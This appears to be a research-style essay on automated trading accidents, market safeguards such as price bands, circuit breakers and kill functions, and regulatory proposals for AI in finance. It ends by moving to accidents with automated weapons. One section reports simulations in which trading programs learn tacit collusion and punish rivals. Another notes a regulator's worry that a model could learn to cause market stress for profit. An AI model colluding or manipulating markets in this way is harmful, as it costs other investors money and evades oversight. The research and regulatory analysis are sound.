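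The gradual selling probably prevented a much larger accident. Further controls suspended many of the orders as they ran, and the trader noticed and cancelled the rest after only $1.4 billion had been sold. An index of European shares outside the UK still fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. It was a British public holiday, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual, which may have contributed to the fall along with the size of the order.

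Britain's banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), blamed the firm's controls more than the trader. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), a team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 alerts, and another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices about suspended orders. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares, but its London desk did not. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

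Both accidents fit the premise that harm depends more on what a system controls than on how much it understands. Knight's program had no market information that would have revealed the error, and Citigroup's selling algorithm followed the trader's instructions. But the accidents also show that ordinary engineering can prevent this kind of failure. A cap on the total size of orders would have limited the damage in either case.

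### Failures between firms

No such cap would have prevented the "flash rally" in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014. At 8:30 a.m. disappointing retail sales figures led investors to buy Treasuries, which raised their prices and so lowered their yields, the return a bond offers a buyer. Between 9:33 and 9:39, with no further news, the yield on 10-year Treasuries dropped by 16 hundredths of a percentage point, and by 9:45 it had regained nearly all of that. The yield's range over the whole day was 37 hundredths of a point, which had been exceeded on only three days since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

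Investigators from five US agencies had trading records that identified the participants. Most trading was between banks and principal trading firms, which use automated strategies to trade with their own money. Both groups had become more cautious before 9:33. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade smaller amounts. The banks moved their prices further apart and for a while offered few or no Treasuries for sale. Each precaution protected the firm that took it, but together they left so few orders waiting that modest purchases moved the price a long way.

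Trading never stopped. *Joint Staff Report*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, who were officials at the agencies involved, puts volume during the 12 minutes at 6 to 10 times its average. As in 2010, heavy trading hid a shortage of firms willing to take the other side of a large order. The investigators could not find one order or firm that had started the movement. Their data left out trades between dealers and their customers, which may partly explain why they found "no single cause".

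The crypto crash of October 2025 is easier to explain, though the records are worse. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, to make large bets with a small deposit. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a price fall of roughly 10% uses up the trader's whole deposit. The exchange's software closes the bet before that happens so that the exchange doesn't lose money itself. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which can push the price down further and trigger the next closure, as with stop orders.

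On 10 October, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* puts the announcement at 4:50 p.m. Eastern time, when ordinary markets were closed, and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to the same minute. On Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges, the crash entered its most intense phase 26 minutes later, which lasted about five minutes. By then the exchange was also closing profitable traders' positions to cover other traders' losses, a last resort called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way during the day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

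So news started the fall and automated selling made it worse, though how much worse is uncertain. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven crypto crashes, notes that Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes detailed records of forced sales. Researchers using its free data have to infer them from changes in trading and in the number of open contracts. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* reports that prices showed no statistical warning before two of seven crashes, including the one in October.

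Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rose from $102,000 to $115,000 by 15 October, according to AMINA, but FTI Consulting describes the crash as the start of a wider decline that continued into December. An opinion article in The National (2025) puts the forced sales at only 0.47% of the total value of cryptocurrencies. White considers the crash a "dress rehearsal" for a systemic crisis. The small percentage can't show whether White is right, because a crisis would depend on who had lent money to the investors who lost it.

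US shares fell much further on 5 November 2026, but this time people sold first. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 6.4% after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised doubts about the building of AI data centres. According to *Wall Street* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relays a Bloomberg analysis, small investors sold first, hedge funds and conventional fund managers followed, and firms using quantitative models then deepened the losses.

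Some of the later selling was mechanical. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of an index's daily return, so after a fall it has to sell, whatever its managers think of the price, to keep its borrowing in proportion to its investors' money. For example, a fund with $100 of investors' money that promises twice the return holds $200 of shares. If the index falls by 6.4%, the fund loses $12.80, leaving $87.20 of investors' money and $187.20 of shares. It now needs only $174.40 of shares, so it must sell $12.80 worth. The Straits Times' *Wall Street fear gauge soars as ‘steamroller’ shows up* reports the bank Nomura's estimate that such funds would sell about $47 billion of shares by the end of the day.

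Asharq Al-Awsat's *من نشوة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى ذعر الأسواق* (2026) reports that prices recovered only part of the loss the next day. Two weeks later they fell again, and the S&P 500 lost 8.6% between 16 and 20 November. UA.News' *Stock markets suffered their biggest drop since 2020* (2026) attributes that fall to expensive technology shares, spending on AI and rising interest rates. Investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth, and a trading halt cannot reverse that.

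### What learning changes

Fixed rules are enough to explain all of these accidents. Learning makes some of the same dangers harder to foresee.

If many firms train similar models on the same price history, the models may make similar predictions and sell at the same time. Something like this happened before modern machine learning. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) studied several days on which funds using statistical strategies suffered unusual losses while the overall stock market was fairly calm. They attribute the losses to one or more large funds selling quickly, which hurt other funds holding the same shares and made them sell too. The funds had chosen their strategies separately, and none could see how much its holdings overlapped with the others'. Machine learning could increase this overlap, or reduce it if firms use different data and methods.

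A model can also behave badly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Severe crashes are rare, so ten years of price data may include only one or two. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Customers and prices had suddenly stopped behaving as they had in the data. Few of these models were for trading, but the same problem applies to trading models. Fixed rules also fail in new conditions, but an engineer can read the 9% rule from 2010 and work out what it will do in a crash, while the only way to find out what a large neural network will do may be to test it in one.

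Learning systems could also collude tacitly, which means holding back from competing without agreeing to do so. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used simulations to test whether trading programs would learn to do this by themselves.

### Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations

Their simulated market has a few speculators who know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, some investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. A speculator who buys x units at price p, when the asset is worth v, makes a profit of (v − p) × x. Large orders push the price towards v, which reduces every speculator's profit per unit. The speculators would earn most as a group if they all placed small orders, but each is tempted to place a larger one.

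A reinforcement-learning program controls each speculator. It tries different orders and keeps a running estimate, Q, of how much each order is worth in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the order, π is the profit from the round and s′ is the next situation. α sets how quickly the program learns, and ρ sets how much weight future profits get. The last term is the value of the best order the program could place next. The programs cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

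They still learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have under competition. This happened in two ways, depending on the market.

Where there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly, the programs learned to punish one another for placing larger orders than usual. When an unusual price suggested that one of them had done so, the others traded aggressively for a while, which removed the gain from the larger order, and later returned to small orders. Economists have long known that human cartels can work like this. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial intelligence".

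Where there was a lot of random trading, or prices already reflected information well, programs could not reliably detect what their rivals were doing, but they still traded cautiously because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program values a large order at 10 and a small one at 8. A few unlucky rounds cut its estimate for the large order to 5, so it switches to small orders and rarely gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If good luck makes it overvalue large orders, it keeps placing them and soon corrects its estimate. Profits on large orders also vary more, so the bias affects their estimates most. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, an effect Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

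In both cases, prices contained less information about what the asset was worth and the market became less liquid. The second route is more troubling for regulators because it involves no agreement, threat or punishment that they could look for, and because simpler programs are no safer than sophisticated ones.

The simulations do not show that real trading firms collude. The programs learned over very many rounds in a market whose rules stayed the same, whereas a real market changes as firms enter, leave and rewrite their software. The best evidence from real businesses comes from petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two German stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Collusion between trading programs would steadily cost other investors money. It could contribute to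 a crash only indirectly, by leaving fewer orders in the market when somebody urgently needs to sell.

### How far firms use learning systems to trade

Surveys show that AI is common in finance but reveal little about its use in trading. The Bank of England and the FCA reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) that 75% of the firms they surveyed already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures cover uses from fraud detection to customer service, so they don't measure how much trading authority firms have given to learning systems.

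In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report on AI. It warned that widely used models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The committee presented both as risks to monitor as firms use more AI, and did not claim to have observed either.

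The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reached a similar position in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Besides correlated trading, it warned about dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing, cyberattacks, and models whose workings firms cannot check. A second FSB report, in October 2025, found that regulators were still in the early stages of monitoring how firms use AI, partly because they lacked data and common definitions. Without data on which firms rely on the same model, regulators cannot tell how closely those firms' trading will match.

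Language-model agents have publicly traded real money on a tiny scale. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade crypto futures for about two weeks, and four of them lost money. One short contest is weak evidence of skill, and newer models may do better. But it showed that someone can easily give a general-purpose model the authority to place trades, even if the model trades badly.

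### From a market accident to a disaster

A trading accident would be a disaster, as the term is used here, only if it did lasting damage to a country's economy. This usually happens through borrowing.

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of shares. Prices fall by 5%, so the shares are worth $95 million and only $5 million of the fund's own money is left. Its lender issues a margin call, a demand that the borrower provide more money or reduce the loan. If the lender insists on the original ten-to-one ratio of shares to the fund's own money, and the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $45 million of shares, almost half of what it owns. If many funds sell at once, prices fall again and more lenders issue margin calls. Some funds cannot repay, their lenders lose money, and weakened banks lend less to ordinary businesses, which then cut jobs.

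| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated orders cause or deepen a sharp fall | Observed, as in 2010 and 2022 |
| The fall leads to margin calls and forced sales | Observed, as in cryptocurrencies in 2025 |
| Forced sales bring down important institutions | Observed in the 2008 crisis, which began with bad mortgage debt |
| Failing institutions reduce lending and cost jobs | Observed after 2008 |
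| An algorithm's failure sets off the whole sequence | Conjecture |

Hedge funds went through the second step in November 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat, relaying the Financial Times, reports that funds cut their borrowed positions as prices fell, and that one hedge fund group then announced it would close part of its share-trading business. This was much less serious than a bank failure. Knight came closer to failing, but because of its own unwanted trades. The SEC order records "significant net capital problems" at Knight but does not describe any other firm collapsing as a result.

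The crash of 19 October 1987 is a better test of the later steps, because prices did not recover the same day. US shares fell by more than a fifth, and many investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices dropped. Brokers faced very large margin calls. The Federal Reserve promised to supply the banking system with cash, and the US economy did not enter a recession until 1990. So even a severe fall deepened by rule-based selling need not damage the wider economy, at least when the central bank responds quickly.

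Debt has played a larger role than trading technology in past financial crises. *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012) covers 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008 and finds that rapid growth in lending strongly predicted financial crises. Nearly all of those crises happened before high-frequency trading existed. This record does not rule out a new kind of crisis caused by algorithms alone, but it contains no example of one.

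Automated trading also has benefits, which a fair estimate of the risk has to include. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automated price quotes in 2003 to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which makes trading cheaper. The SEC and the FCA both acknowledge that automation lowers costs, even in their findings against Knight and Citigroup. The U.S. Treasury report raises, but does not answer, the harder question of whether better liquidity on most days comes with rare but severe shortages.

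Such a shortage would be most dangerous in a market that institutions all depend on, when they are already deep in debt. Britain had a warning of this in September 2022, although algorithms did not start it. The government announced large unfunded tax cuts, the price of its bonds fell, and pension funds that had used borrowed money had to sell bonds to meet margin calls, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stepped in five days after the announcement and eventually bought £19.3 billion of bonds. That was soon enough for pension funds, some of which needed days to raise cash. On Hyperliquid in 2025, the worst of the forced selling came less than half an hour after the bad news.

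## Rules for automated trading

Regulators wrote most of the current US rules on automated trading after the flash crash of 2010, and each rule addresses a particular failure.

| Failure | US rule | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| One share's price collapses because buyers are briefly missing | Limit Up-Limit Down | Blocks trades outside a price band, then pauses trading in that share |
| The whole market falls too fast for buyers to respond | Market-wide circuit breaker | Halts all share trading after a fall of 7%, 13% or 20% |
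| Shares trade at placeholder prices | Stub-quote ban | Makes dealers keep their quotes near the best available price |
| A faulty program floods the market with orders | Market Access Rule | Makes brokers check orders against limits before sending them |
| An exchange's own computers fail | Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges test their systems, plan for outages and report them |
| Investigators cannot reconstruct what happened | Consolidated Audit Trail | Records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and share options |

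The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) lists five of these six among the SEC's responses to the crash. The exception is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC had proposed a few months before the crash.

### Price bands for single shares

Limit Up-Limit Down sets a floor and a ceiling for the price of each share. It began in April 2013, replacing a simpler system of halts, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. According to the LULD Plan website, which the exchanges run, the band is a percentage either side of a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes:

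Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For shares above $3, the percentage is normally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others.

Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in 2010. If the current rule had applied, and trades over the previous five minutes had averaged exactly $40, the floor would have been 40 − (40 × 0.05) = $38 and the ceiling $42. Someone could still have offered to buy at one cent, but no exchange could have executed the trade. If the lowest price any seller was asking had dropped to $38, the share would have entered a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the orders at the limit or the sellers cancel them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause for another five.

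The band moves with the price. The reference price changes once the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%, so an average of $39.60 would have lowered Accenture's floor to $37.62. A share that falls gradually can therefore lose a fifth of its value in an afternoon without a pause in trading.

The SEC concluded in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) that the bands had worked. Exchanges cancelled fewer trades than before, and over 90% of limit states ended within five seconds, which suggests that most of these price falls came from very brief shortages of orders. One study had found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares under the bands than under the earlier halts, but its data came from before the exchanges fixed a fault in how they set the day's first reference price.

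The bands need to be narrow enough to prevent absurd prices but wide enough to let trading continue when investors have good reason to change their minds about a company. Until 2020 the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most, and a disproportionate number of mistaken trades happened then. The exchanges proposed ending the doubling. Their own data suggested that this could quadruple the number of limit states and pauses in shares, but they expected traders to adjust their quotes to the narrower bands. The SEC approved the change, which took effect on 24 February 2020, just as fears about Covid-19 made the whole market volatile.

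### 24 August 2015

The bands had already faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy made US shares open sharply lower and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that more than 1,000 of the pauses, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

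An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade the shares in it, and that morning they often could do neither. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) examined the opening, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings. The New York Stock Exchange, which opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, five minutes after trading began elsewhere. The number of ETF shares offered or sought near the best price was more than 90% below normal.

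Trading pauses then made some funds even harder to price. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 ETFs, of which 90 paused at least once. One paused 11 times, for a total of at least 55 minutes. The analysis also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. In SPY and a similar Vanguard fund, the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. In an iShares fund that paused twice, the price gap reached more than 250 times its usual size between the pauses.

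The comparison is suggestive because the three funds held much the same shares. But a fund pauses only after it reaches the edge of its price band, so the iShares fund was already in trouble before it paused. Cornerstone Research, the consultancy that did the work for the SEC, called it exploratory and did not test for causation.

The market-wide halt arguably should have stopped all trading that morning, but it never triggered. It depends on the S&P 500 index, which used the previous Friday's closing price for each company until its shares opened in New York. The published index fell by only 5.2%, while the actual value of SPY's holdings fell by 8%. A halt at 7% might have given the exchange time to open the remaining shares, but it might also have been unnecessary, because SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40.

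Exchanges changed the rules in 2017 so that, after a pause, trading in a share can resume anywhere only once its main exchange has held an auction, which brings the waiting orders together. If the auction produces no price within set limits, the exchange extends it and gradually widens the limits. The exchanges told the SEC that this had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018, but acknowledged that nothing like August 2015 had happened since.

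### Market-wide halts

The first US market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988, a year after the October 1987 crash. Their triggers were set in points on the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies instead of percentages, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could halt trading. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the index in 1988. By October 1997 the trigger was 350 points, only 4.5% of the index, and a fairly ordinary bad day was enough to halt the market for half an hour. Prices fell again when it reopened, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. Exchanges then raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high to halt trading in 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9%.

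The present rule is a compromise between those two experiences. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The first two triggers apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day.

The 7% halt first came into use in March 2020, on four days when investors were reacting to the pandemic.

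| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which supplied these figures, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts and large firms that trade on those exchanges, including BlackRock and Citadel Securities. It could not observe what would have happened without a halt.

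*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* makes a more careful attempt by comparing the change in one group with the change in another. Volatility and the cost of trading rose immediately after each reopening, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

None of the four halts ended the fall, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to, because the pandemic had reduced what many companies were worth. Hui Chen, an economist at MIT, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether exchanges needed to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A halt is much more useful in a crash like the one in 2010, when buyers needed only a moment to return.

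### The magnet effect

Some economists think that circuit breakers can bring on the falls they are meant to interrupt. An investor who has to sell today, and who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall, has a reason to sell when the fall reaches 5% or 6%. If many investors reason this way, their sales push the price towards the trigger.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market that halts trading when prices fall to a set threshold. As prices approached the threshold, volatility rose steeply, which made a halt more likely, and trading surged. They report that real market data support these predictions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as the decline neared the 7% trigger. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a market whose fall was accelerating for other reasons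 would also reach the trigger.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, which the exchanges' trade body published, found the opposite in trading records from the same month. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group adds that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% trigger, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% trigger. If the triggers strongly attracted prices, the index should have reached them on both days, but two days are a small sample.

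China's experience is the best evidence for the magnet effect. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both triggers on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines the separate daily limits on each share's price movement. On one measure, the pull of those limits grew sixfold when the whole market came within 3% of a halt, but this result comes from a small group of shares.

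China's two triggers were two percentage points apart. After the first halt, traders knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. The US triggers of 1997 were also close together, and the second one closed the market. So the magnet effect is probably real when the triggers are close together and the second ends trading for the day. The case against the present US triggers of 7% and 13% is much weaker, because they are further apart and each stops trading for only 15 minutes. Only the 20% trigger closes the market for the day, and the US market has never reached it.

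### Controls before an order reaches the market

Trading halts take effect only after prices have moved, while the Market Access Rule applies earlier, at the broker that sends the order. Some brokers used to let clients trade on an exchange in the broker's name with few checks. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* warned that a poorly funded broker could endanger others by doing this, and supported the SEC's proposal for the rule. The rule requires the broker's software to reject any order that would exceed a credit or capital limit, or whose size or price suggests a mistake.

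Knight Capital had commissioned that paper. Its own accident came a year after brokers had to comply with the rule, and led to the SEC's first penalty under it, $12 million. The legal duty to have a limit did little good at Knight because nobody had connected the limit to the program that sent the orders.

The European Union regulates trading firms more directly through its financial markets law, MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and check that it works with each exchange's systems. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a "kill function", a way to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU, so the Citigroup accident of 2022 happened despite them.

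A kill function is most useful against a runaway program, but it cannot undo trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever its program had already bought. If a market maker uses one to cancel its orders, other traders also have fewer orders to trade against. If many market makers did so in the same minute, each would be safer, but the market could be left with hardly any buyers.

The Consolidated Audit Trail helps regulators explain accidents but does not prevent them. In 2010 SEC staff had to piece together share-trading records from many exchanges and brokers. The audit trail also includes orders that never led to a trade, which would show who withdrew from the market during a crash. But it does not cover futures, so it would not fill that gap in the E-mini records.

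### Regulation AT

In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules for US futures that were closer to the European approach. Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, would have prescribed risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It would also have required some firms that traded only their own money to register with the CFTC. The most disputed part concerned source code, the text of the trading programs. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, firms would have had to keep this code in an archive open to the regulator.

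The CFTC received 54 letters about the first version and 19 more after a public meeting, all 19 of which expressed concern. A revised version in 2016 required controls at two levels instead of three and changed the provisions on code, but firms and exchanges still objected. They argued that the controls would overlap, that the costs exceeded the benefits and that one set of detailed rules could not suit every business. They objected most strongly to handing over code without a subpoena. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable property, and a leak from the regulator could expose it to competitors.

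In June 2020, the CFTC voted three to two to abandon the plan. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, criticised the assumption that automated trading is inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also argued that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have stayed fixed while markets changed, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator. The commission instead proposed three principles, under which exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are reasonable.

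Tarbert makes a good point about outdated lists, and exchanges have their own reasons to keep their systems running. A comment quoted in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* points out that CME already bans anyone from recklessly sending messages that could disrupt its systems. But exchanges also earn fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, says in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) that the new principles drew on extensive discussions with its members. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) accepted that algorithms had improved markets in normal conditions, but noted studies showing that some kinds could worsen periods of stress.

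The loss of source-code access probably matters less than the loss of registration. Code alone reveals little about how a program will interact with others, and even less if the program has learned its behaviour from data. The CFTC can still subpoena the code after an accident. With registration, it would have known in advance which firms to watch.

### Proposals for learning systems

The most detailed proposals for AI in trading come from IMF economists at the International Monetary Fund, in a chapter of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. They make five recommendations to financial authorities:

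1. Adjust circuit breakers, and review margin requirements (the deposits that traders must hold against losses), to allow for very fast price moves caused by AI.
2. Collect more data on large traders, including hedge funds and other firms that are not banks.
3. Ask regulated firms to map the data, models and computer systems they depend on, inside and outside the firm.
4. Agree across authorities on which AI suppliers are critical to the financial system, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks.
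5. Protect the integrity, efficiency and resilience of over-the-counter markets, where dealers trade directly with one another instead of on an exchange, as AI spreads there.

The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2025), a shorter version, adds that firms other than banks should have to identify themselves and disclose information relevant to AI. It also recommends that authorities consider whether central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and cover the loss if either defaults, could withstand an AI-driven crash.

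Most of the five recommendations extend existing rules. The third is the most useful addition, because it would supply some of the data on shared models that regulators lack. None deals specifically with tacit collusion between trading programs. The economists consider larger changes a medium- to long-term concern, not an emergency. Funds whose portfolios AI selects held less than $1 billion in total, and most of the firms the economists interviewed were uncomfortable with letting AI trade without human oversight.

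Regulators have mostly kept to general rules since then. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that brokers and advisers use with clients, and another that would have extended Regulation SCI to large brokers. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not trading, which remains under MiFID II. In Britain the FCA has said it will apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing special ones, and in 2025 it invited firms to test AI systems under its supervision. If learning systems fail in a new way, most of the controls available to stop them will have been designed for programs that follow fixed rules. A price band works the same way whatever kind of program sent the order, but testing in advance is much less reliable for a learning system.

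### Why the rules work for shares and less well elsewhere

Several features of US share trading make these controls possible. Orders go to a limited number of venues, whose software can refuse to execute them, so a halt does not depend on traders choosing to stop. Most firms also want a malfunctioning market to stop, and they lose little by stopping when their competitors have to stop too. Detailed records let exchanges see which pauses were unnecessary and adjust the rules. The SEC can also approve a single plan that binds every stock exchange.

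Coordination is harder when trading involves more than one regulator. The SEC does not oversee futures, and CME does not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. In March 2020, CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped the related futures by hand about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded. By comparison, the halt just before the recovery in 2010 lasted five seconds. Since March 2020, CME and the stock exchanges have brought their rules closer together. For example, futures now resume five minutes before shares to give share traders an idea of where prices are heading.

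A trading halt in one market can also harm another. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England thought trading pauses at CME might have amplified a sudden fall in the pound in October 2016. Currencies trade mainly between dealers around the world, and no authority can stop all those dealers, so the pound kept trading while one of the most visible sources of its price was unavailable.

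Limit Up-Limit Down does not apply outside 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Three of the four market-wide halts in March 2020 came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen overnight as far as CME allowed. In its position paper *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver calls for coordinated halts across shares and futures before the market opens.

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, and no authority can halt every exchange at once. Each large exchange could stop trading on its own platform, and a pause during the forced sales of October 2025 might have given traders time to add money to their accounts. But an exchange that stops alone loses business to the others while its customers watch prices fall elsewhere.

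## Accidents with automated and autonomous weapons

Weapons have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to refuse an order or halt all trading, so their operators have to catch mistakes themselves, often within a minute. Armies and navies have used highly automated weapons since the 1980s, mainly for air defence, because missiles can arrive too fast for people to handle every step. These weapons have shot down several friendly or civilian aircraft, and the inquiries that followed are the best evidence of how such accidents happen.

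### From detection to firing

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its radar detects an object, and its software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The operator or the software then chooses whether to attack. In an attack, a launcher fires an interceptor missile that steers itself to the target.

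Operators can intervene at several of these points. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they can check the classification against outside information, approve or stop the launch, and abort the missile in flight. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for over 35 years.

How much the operator matters depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. Paul Scharre, who had earlier helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes three kinds of control in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

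| Kind of control | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The weapon waits | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Supervised autonomous | The weapon fires | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Fully autonomous | The weapon fires, and the operator could not have stepped in | Harpy, a flying munition that searches for radars and crashes into them |

Only the weapons in the last two rows count as autonomous weapons. But an operator has little control over a weapon if they have only seconds to use a veto or always give approval when asked.

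### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the US built in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and software is more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

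That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to direct each step. The number of Scuds that Patriot hit is disputed, but according to Hawley the Army came home confident in the system. It then cut its crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

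On 23 March 2003 (24 March according to Scharre), during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. A separate electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the mistake, but it worked poorly, as training exercises had already shown. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so a person had to approve the launch. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the software's classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

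Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, reports that tests before the Tornado's loss had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or trained operators to expect it. Two days after the loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

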